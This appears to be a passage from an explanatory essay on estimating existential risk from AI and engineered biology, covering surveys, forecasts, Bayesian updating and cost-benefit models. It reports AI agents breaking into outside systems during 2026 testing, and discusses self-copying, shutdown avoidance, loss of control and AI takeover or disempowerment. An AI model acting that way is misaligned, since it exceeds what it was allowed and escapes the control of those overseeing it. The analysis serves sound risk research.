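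Many AI experts have never come across this debate. Only 21% of those surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. We can't tell from a single survey whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether people who already worry seek them out.

### What people and AI models estimate

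Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known numerical estimates of existential risks. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural hazards together. His total of 1 in 6 also included human-caused dangers that he did not name or that nobody has foreseen. He offered these personal judgements as a guide to the order of magnitude. His estimate for AI was a thousand times his estimate for all natural hazards, so AI would still be a much larger risk even if the estimates were off by a large factor.

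*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the survey of 2,778 researchers mentioned in the last section. The survey dates from October 2023, which is old for this field. In response to one wording of the question, 1,321 researchers gave their probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The mean is arguably the better summary for an expected-value calculation, because if every researcher is equally likely to be right, the probability to use is the average of their answers. But averaging also gives a lot of influence to anyone who answers with a figure like 90%.

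*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that policy view with a p(doom) of 1% or 50%, so the result can't be converted into a probability.

The most careful recent human forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 round, in which panel members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They gave separate estimates for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress,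 where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first. Smaller accidents seem fairly likely, since the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

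The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. Each week, its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median forecast of four leading models, each of which does its own web searches before answering. At the launch in September 2026, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the human experts' figure. The individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Forecasts for 2030 were about 1.4 times as high when the models assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than they otherwise predicted.

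Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the wording from the 2023 survey to question 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers. In total, 88% of answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, about 13% at the top of the price range compared with 7% at the bottom.

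The 241 models are far from independent judges. If they were independent, their average would be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point. But they learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that they are unlikely to be giving independent judgements, so their agreement is very weak evidence. AIRO's models may have a similar problem, since a web search on the subject will quickly turn up other people's forecasts.

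Individual statements have become more alarming. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Others gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

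In November the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published a warning addressed to loved ones. Deccan Chronicle reported it under the headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), but a "risk to humanity" could mean anything from extinction to something much milder.

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collects some better-known estimates, which range from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10–20%, and adds that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

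| Date | Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 10% |
| 2022 | Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
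| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| 10 September 2026 | AIRO's four AI models | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
| 6 November 2026 | 241 language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
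| November 2026 | Jurkovic | "Risk to humanity" | 2030 | 50% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Forecasts of a global catastrophe, meaning the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, include extinction, so forecasts of extinction alone should be lower. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast both, which gives a rough idea of the gap. For AI, the superforecasters thought extinction was about a sixth as likely as a global catastrophe, and the experts thought it was a quarter as likely. If the same ratios hold for LEAP's experts, their 5% forecast for a global catastrophe by 2100 implies around a 1% chance of extinction.

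Disempowerment, however, need not kill anyone. Carlsmith's estimate and the survey of researchers include it, but LEAP's main question does not. Someone who thought an AI takeover would be bloodless could consistently give a p(doom) of 30% and a 1% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. LEAP's figures are therefore not an upper limit on existential risk.

Definitions can also change as a number passes from one writer to another. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute reports his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a very different claim.

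Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a probability of extinction also needs a deadline, since surviving for a fixed period is different from never going extinct. Hubinger's 10% within a decade would come to over 20% by 2050 if the danger stayed the same each year. AIRO's figure for 2050 is only 6%, even though it covers a less extreme event. Matching the definitions would not remove this disagreement, and Hubinger's figure for 2050 would be at least 10% even if all of the danger fell in the next ten years. The gap between AIRO's 6% and the 10% from Kauk's 241 models is much easier to explain, because Kauk's question had no deadline and included disempowerment.

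Some forecasts, such as Marcus Williams's 70%, are conditional on nobody intervening. His figure would be compatible with a low overall estimate if regulation were both likely and effective. The LEAP experts' 2% for 2050 is unconditional, so it includes the effect of whatever they expect governments to do.

The remaining problem is that survey results depend on who answers. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs an AI safety institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk. They answered nearly the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023, but were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Their median estimate was about 50% before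 the talk and about 70% afterwards. These people had chosen to attend a talk about that book, so they were not a representative sample. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

The survey of researchers may have a milder form of the same bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the organisers invited about 20,000 people, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He thought many of the questions assumed the existential-risk point of view.

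In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, about 40% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something similarly bad. In the discussion under it, Christiano considered whether worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest. If so, the true share among all the researchers invited would still be about 18%.

### What the worried and the sceptical disagree about

Different questions and self-selection can't fully explain the disagreement, because people who answer the same question still disagree after weeks of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether they would in April and May 2023, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls.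 The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group 31.

The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The sceptics' median went from 0.1% to 0.12%. Members of each group could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

Both the worried group and the sceptics thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90% respectively. They disagreed about what would happen next. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics thought AI would take far longer to get from doing most mental work to surpassing people at everything. They also expected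 dangerous goals to be rarer in AI systems, killing all humans to be harder, and society to respond better.

The groups' forecasts were much closer on a question about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being in that time. This is a broader set of outcomes than existential catastrophe, which partly explains the agreement. Still, many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, so it would be inaccurate to say they think AI is safe.

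These disagreements rested on different ideas of what normally happens. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group noted that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and concluded that a less intelligent species does badly when a more intelligent one appears. They were also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

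Each side can argue that the other's expected outcome is unlikely because it depends on many conditions. If catastrophe requires six things to happen and each has a 60% chance, the total is under 5%. But the worried group's summary of its position began with the claim that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right. If survival requires six things to go right and each has a 90% chance, humanity has only a 53% chance of surviving. The arithmetic is the same, but the two sides disagree about which outcome to expect by default. Past experience supports the sceptics only to the extent that AI resembles earlier technologies.

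The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether the evaluator METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The question still mattered to both groups, because theory had not persuaded the sceptics, who said that real demonstrations would.

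### How far new evidence should move an estimate

Bayes's rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies. Let *H* be the hypothesis that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and *E* some new piece of evidence:

**P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]**

Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% and then learns of an alarming incident. They think such an incident had a 60% chance of happening if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 30% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their new estimate is (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.315, or about 9.5%.

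Only the ratio of 60% to 30% matters here, so any evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't gives the same result. In betting odds, 5% is 1 to 19, and doubling the odds gives 2 to 19.

The rule also explains why the two groups could read the same news and still disagree widely. Evidence that raises one person's estimate from 5% to 9.5% raises a sceptic's from 0.12% to 0.24%. To get from 0.12% to the worried group's 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and hardly any single event is that informative.

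During 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems while their developers or evaluators were testing them. This is good evidence that capable agents will sometimes cross limits set for them, and that their developers can't yet reliably contain them. It is relevant to Carlsmith's steps about alignment and power-seeking, and it gives us less reason to be reassured, as Thorstad is, by a model's polite answers. It is not evidence that the agents wanted lasting power over people, since an agent may break into a computer simply to finish its task. It is also little evidence about whether such systems could defeat governments determined to stop them, the step where Carlsmith thought humanity had a better than even chance.

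How much the incidents should raise anyone's estimate depends on how likely they would have been in a world where AI turns out fine. They may have been quite likely, because powerful new software often misbehaves before its makers learn to control it. In that case, a likelihood ratio of two to one in favor of catastrophe is more plausible than ten to one.

Applying the rule afresh to each new report would also be wrong. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, would raise an estimate from 5% to 98%. But ten break-ins by agents with similar training, in similar tests, are far from independent. Once the first few have shown that agents behave this way, another similar break-in should change the estimate very little.

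## How likely is a catastrophe from engineered biology?

Smallpox killed perhaps 500 million people in the twentieth century, and the Black Death killed about a tenth of the world's population in the fourteenth, but humanity has survived every epidemic so far. Whether an engineered pathogen could do much worse depends on what has limited natural diseases and whether a designer could remove those limits.

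### What stops a disease from killing everyone

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, list the main obstacles to a disease causing human extinction: it would have to reach remote populations, kill even people with rare genetic resistance, and get past detection, treatment and other countermeasures. Evolution may also protect people, because deadlier diseases are often less contagious. A virus that kills its host quickly has less time to spread.

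Even the worst disease outbreaks on record fall well short of human extinction. After Europeans brought several new diseases to North America, the Western Abenaki lost 98% of their population. The same loss worldwide would leave about 166 million survivors. Among animals, disease has driven some amphibians extinct, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention only one mammal lost this way, a species of rat on Christmas Island.

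Engineering would weaken some of these obstacles more than others. The trade-off between deadliness and contagiousness limits what natural selection tends to produce, but a designer could select for both. No known disease combines the worst levels of contagiousness, deadliness, global reach and resistance to treatment, though each occurs in some disease. Researchers have altered several of these traits in the laboratory, and the Soviet weapons programme developed agents that resisted therapies. Even so, one organism may not be able to have all the worst traits at once, since strengthening one may weaken another.

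Distance and physical barriers are harder to engineer around than drugs and vaccines. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* points out that someone could in theory design a pathogen to evade every known drug and vaccine, but it would still have to get into people's bodies, so good masks should work against it. An attacker might respond by giving the pathogen a long incubation period, so that it spreads widely before anyone thinks to wear a mask.

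A deliberate catastrophe also requires someone who wants to cause one. Few people try to use disease as a weapon, and most of those have limited aims. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, but it lacked the ability. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a biological weapon capable of ending humanity, though they worry that the logic of nuclear deterrence could one day lead a state to build one.

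### Three estimates from 2017

To find out whether preventing such a catastrophe was worth the money, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated its probability in three ways. They described the results as initial guesses.

The simplest approach was to use an existing survey. At a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, participants gave a median 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one. The survey's main advantage is that participants estimated the chance of extinction directly. But it was informal, nobody had checked the respondents' calibration, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes are probably more worried than most.

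Another estimate starts from research that deliberately creates pathogens with the potential to cause a pandemic. A 2015 assessment by the firm Gryphon Scientific put the chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe:

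**0.00016 × 0.0001 = 1.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> a year**

**0.008 × 0.0001 = 8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> a year**

Research accidents happen. 80,000 Hours describes a flu strain that emerged in 1977 and was almost identical to one that circulated in 1950, which suggests that it came from a faulty vaccine trial. No such evidence supports the figure of 1 in 10,000, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary".

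Their remaining method extends the pattern of past attacks with a power law. Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism had found an exponent of about 0.5, which means that each tenfold increase in casualties makes an attack about three times rarer. The share of attacks that kill more than five billion people would then be:

**(5 billion)<sup>−0.5</sup> = 1 / √5,000,000,000 ≈ 1 / 70,700 ≈ 0.000014**

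Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year, and a 10% chance that the collapse following five billion deaths would end in extinction:

**0.000014 × 1 × 0.1 = 1.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> a year**

They repeated the calculation for war, with an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars that killed over five billion people, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gives an annual extinction risk of 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

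| Method | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | About 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | About 2% |
| Laboratory research | 1.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> to 8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law for terrorism | 1.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.014% |
| Power law for war | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.005% |

The highest of these figures is more than 10,000 times the lowest, partly because they cover different dangers. The conference participants could consider technology not yet invented, while the other methods rely on past attacks, past wars or the laboratories of about 2015. Even added together, the highest figures for research, terrorism and war come to less than 0.03% per century, far below the survey's 2%.

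The calculations also depend on guesses about how likely a terrible pandemic is to cause extinction, which is the question in dispute. Changing the 10% in the power-law model to 1% lowers the answer tenfold, and no data show which figure is better.

The assumption of one attack a year looks more solid, but it comes from a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of which were hoaxes or threats. Only one, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed anyone. The formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, so it should use a rate of one attack in 42 years, which would lower the estimate to about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> a year.

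The calculations may also be too low. Millett and Snyder-Beattie stress that historical data leave out technology that lets far more people build advanced weapons, which they consider the main source of future risk. They also argue, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg did, that uncertainty about a very small probability should usually raise it. Someone who gives the survey's 2% a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise accepts 0.03%, arrives at about 0.23%. Nearly all of that comes from the survey, which was informal and dates from 2008, so the answer depends on how much trust it deserves.

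### What experts expect AI to change

Forecasters have better evidence about smaller epidemics. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

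The participants then considered 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a given level of skill by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. In that scenario, the median expert's forecast rose from about 0.3% (1 in 330) to 1.5% (1 in 67). The generalists gave similar answers.

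The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with two kinds of safeguard in place. First, AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download them, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. The experts thus expected these safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

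The 0.4% forecast assumes measures that work and apply widely. According to 80,000 Hours, some DNA suppliers still don't screen orders, and researchers have repeatedly shown that dangerous orders can get past suppliers that do. The forecast therefore can't be used as an estimate of the risk under today's partial safeguards.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar probabilities by combining historical cases with expert judgement, a different method, and considers only attackers acting alone. If AI made an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates able to build a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people, so a threshold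 of 100,000 deaths can make the danger sound much smaller than it is.

### How the forecasts have held up

Most of the experts in the 2025 study expected AI to reach these skills between 2030 and 2040, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. When the institute later asked a different group about a very similar event, their median estimate of the annual risk was still 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% that o3's result might suggest. They may have doubted that a written test shows what an amateur could do in a laboratory.

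A randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site supports that doubt. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while the rest could also use language models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

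The result surprised the 77 forecasters, whose median prediction for the group with AI was 27%. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. After learning it, those who answered a second survey lowered their median forecast of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn large numbers of beginners into competent virologists. It can't rule out a modest benefit, because there were only about four successes in one group and five in the other. It also didn't test how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. The forecasters thought the risk would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

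Models have improved a lot since then. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review by Anka Reuel, Stephen Casper and colleagues, examined whether language models and biological design tools increase the danger. *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the review found no immediate risk, but that OpenAI judged its models to be approaching "high risk" by April 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 made people about 2.5 times as good at tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) report in *Biosecurity Strategy* that by October 2026 models could outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

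AI has also helped create new viruses. 80,000 Hours describes AI-designed ones that infect only bacteria, differ substantially from any in nature, and kill bacteria more efficiently than natural ones. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) treats such work as a reason to build defences before anyone can use AI to make an effective weapon. These viruses pose no direct threat to people, and designing one that could spread among humans and evade immunity may be much harder.

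Some people are trying to get help with dangerous work. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic has made public five cases of people who concealed which country they were in and sought Claude's help to enhance a pathogen or toxin. The cases are evidence about the users' intentions, but little evidence about whether any of them could have carried out the work.

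NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise about a fictional AI-assisted pandemic. Its report, *safeguarding against global catastrophe*, concluded that AI is making biological weapons easier to build and increasing the maximum harm they could do. Most of the forecasts above concern how easy the weapons are to build, but the maximum harm matters more for the risk of extinction.

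Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law gives a rough way to connect the risk of a large epidemic with the risk of extinction. With one attack a year, it implies a 0.32% annual chance of an attack that kills more than 100,000 people, almost exactly the experts' baseline. The match is partly luck, given the problem with the attack rate. But if the pattern held and AI raised the risk of such an epidemic to 1.5%, the risk of extinction would also rise about fivefold, to around 7 × 10<sup>−6</sup> a year or 0.07% per century. Extinction risk would rise by less if AI mainly helped amateurs cause small outbreaks, and could rise by much more if AI helped a skilled team trying to build the worst possible weapon.

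The Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO forecasts also cover biological risk, but they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 study. They add up the harm from human-caused epidemics, including illness and economic damage as well as deaths, and $220 billion of damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths. A costly epidemic that killed few people could therefore reach the threshold.

AIRO's forecasts of global catastrophe are a better guide to how much risk its models assign to causes other than AI. In September 2026 the models estimated an 8.5% chance that something would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050, and a 6% chance that AI would do so. That leaves roughly 2.5 percentage points for everything else, including nuclear war, natural pandemics and engineered pathogens made without AI. The human experts on the institute's panel gave 4.2% and 2%, which leaves 2.2 points. The models' estimate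 for AI is three times the experts', but their estimate for everything else is only slightly higher.

### Mirror life

Forecasts based on known pathogens could miss an entirely new kind of danger. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, warned about one called mirror life. Many of life's molecules have a "handedness", like gloves. DNA is right-handed, and the building blocks of proteins are left-handed. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. None is known in nature, and nobody can make one yet, but 80,000 Hours reports that mirror bacteria might become possible within a decade.

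The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems, because immune defences have to fit the molecules they recognise. The bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and would have few natural predators to keep their numbers down. One of the scientists compared living in a contaminated area to having a severe immune deficiency, since contact with dust or soil could be fatal.

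An ordinary pandemic needs people to carry it, so a remote community can escape by having no visitors. Bacteria that spread through soil and wildlife could reach that community without them. Mirror bacteria might therefore threaten extinction in a way that even a very deadly flu would not. But there is no mirror organism to study, so nobody can say how well one would survive outside a laboratory.

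The group recommended that scientists not create mirror organisms unless research shows that doing so would be safe. Its members thought safer methods could probably provide most of the benefits. The recommendation has no legal force, but it carries unusual weight because many members had been working towards mirror bacteria themselves. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund now promotes further discussion of the risks. This danger is easier to avoid than most, because a mirror cell would be extremely difficult to build and the few people who might manage it have already heard the warning.

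### Doubts about extinction

80,000 Hours refers readers who want a sceptical view of extreme biological risks to a series of posts by David Thorstad. In his work on AI, Thorstad argues that a strong claim needs an equally strong argument. The same standard is hard to meet for the claim that a pathogen could cause human extinction. Pathogens have repeatedly killed millions, but to cause extinction, one would have to overcome every obstacle, including distance, and any survivors would have to die out too.

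Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a pandemic could lead to extinction and then guess how often it would, so their calculations can't settle the matter. A sceptic who thinks the chance is zero can reject the guess without disputing any of the data. The expert forecasts don't help much either. The 2022 tournament's specialists put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at a hundred times the superforecasters' figure, and 80,000 Hours notes that the organisers chose specialists who already worked on catastrophic risks.

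History also gives the sceptics some support, since societies have recovered from epidemics that killed half their people. 80,000 Hours replies that those losses were local, so the survivors could trade with and learn from neighbouring societies, whereas an engineered pandemic might kill more than half of the population everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a slower recovery, but four billion survivors would still be as many people as were alive in the 1970s.

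A probability of exactly zero is harder to defend. The obstacles to extinction come from the limits of present diseases and technology, and mirror life shows that an obstacle that looked permanent might not be. A careful sceptic could say that extinction is very unlikely, perhaps a hundred times less likely than the power-law model implies. Expected deaths from extinction, counting only people now alive, would then fall from about 12,000 a year to about 120.

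A sceptic about extinction still has strong reasons to support many of the same precautions. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates 12,000 additional deaths a year without any extinction. The disagreement about extinction matters far more to someone who also counts future generations.

### Why the risks from AI and biology can't simply be added

It is tempting to add Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI to his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, but the correct rule for two events is:

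**P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)**

The last term matters whenever one catastrophe belongs to both categories. A terrorist might use a chatbot to help make a virus. An AI system that had escaped human control might use a pathogen to weaken humanity, which 80,000 Hours points out would take far fewer resources than launching a nuclear missile. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 6%, the chance of an engineered pandemic is 3%, and 2 percentage points of each come from pandemics that AI helped to cause. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 7%, whereas simply adding the two chances would give 9%.

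Organisations draw the boundary between AI catastrophes and other catastrophes in different places. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a Lancet commission on threats to health counted AI-built biological weapons as malicious use of AI and listed pandemics separately. AIRO counts a catastrophe as AI-caused if AI was the "proximate cause", but forecasters could easily disagree about whether that includes a chatbot that advised a terrorist. One member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) thought war was fairly likely, largely because of superintelligent AI, and wasn't sure which category such a war belonged in.

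Counting the same catastrophe twice also exaggerates the benefit of preventing it. In the example above, suppose better screening of DNA orders prevents a quarter of the AI-assisted pandemics. The AI risk falls from 6% to 5.5%, and the pandemic risk from 3% to 2.5%. Adding the two reductions gives a full percentage point, but the overall chance of catastrophe falls by only half a point, from 7% to 6.5%.

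## How much would be lost, and does the case depend on people not yet born?

Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing those later lives would be a loss, but almost everyone agrees that the deaths would be. Governments have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths.

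### What people would pay to avoid a 1% risk of dying

The method uses the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay, per expected death prevented, for small cuts in their own risk of dying. Researchers estimate it from surveys, or from behaviour such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This isn't the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death, or a judgement of what any particular person is worth.

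Ten million dollars is a common round figure for the United States, and now a rather low one. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million. At the lower figure, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

**0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000**

to each person. US output per head is about $85,000 a year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's output to escape a 1% risk of extinction. People could spread the payment out, since it protects all the years they have left. Over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output.

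That figure may overstate what people would pay. The estimates are based on tiny risks, and someone who can easily pay $1,000 may not be able to pay $100,000. The figure is also lower in poor countries because people there have less money to spend on safety, though their lives matter just as much.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones builds a model on this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He was struck that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

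The model has one average person, who divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If nobody spends anything on safety, the chance of extinction is 1%. Money can remove at most half of that, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The remaining risk is therefore

**0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5<sup>G</sup>**

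where *G* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The person values their own life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

On these assumptions, the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP each year for the decade. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if the person also cares about one future generation as large as the present population.

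Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including extinction risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, still without counting future generations. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). In a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

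These shares look too high given the model's starting value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of output, or $134,000 per person. By the formula above, that lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of what it costs. The model appears to count the safety gained from all ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one. If it counted the lost consumption from all ten years, then on the baseline assumptions even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety, and the best choice would be to spend nothing.

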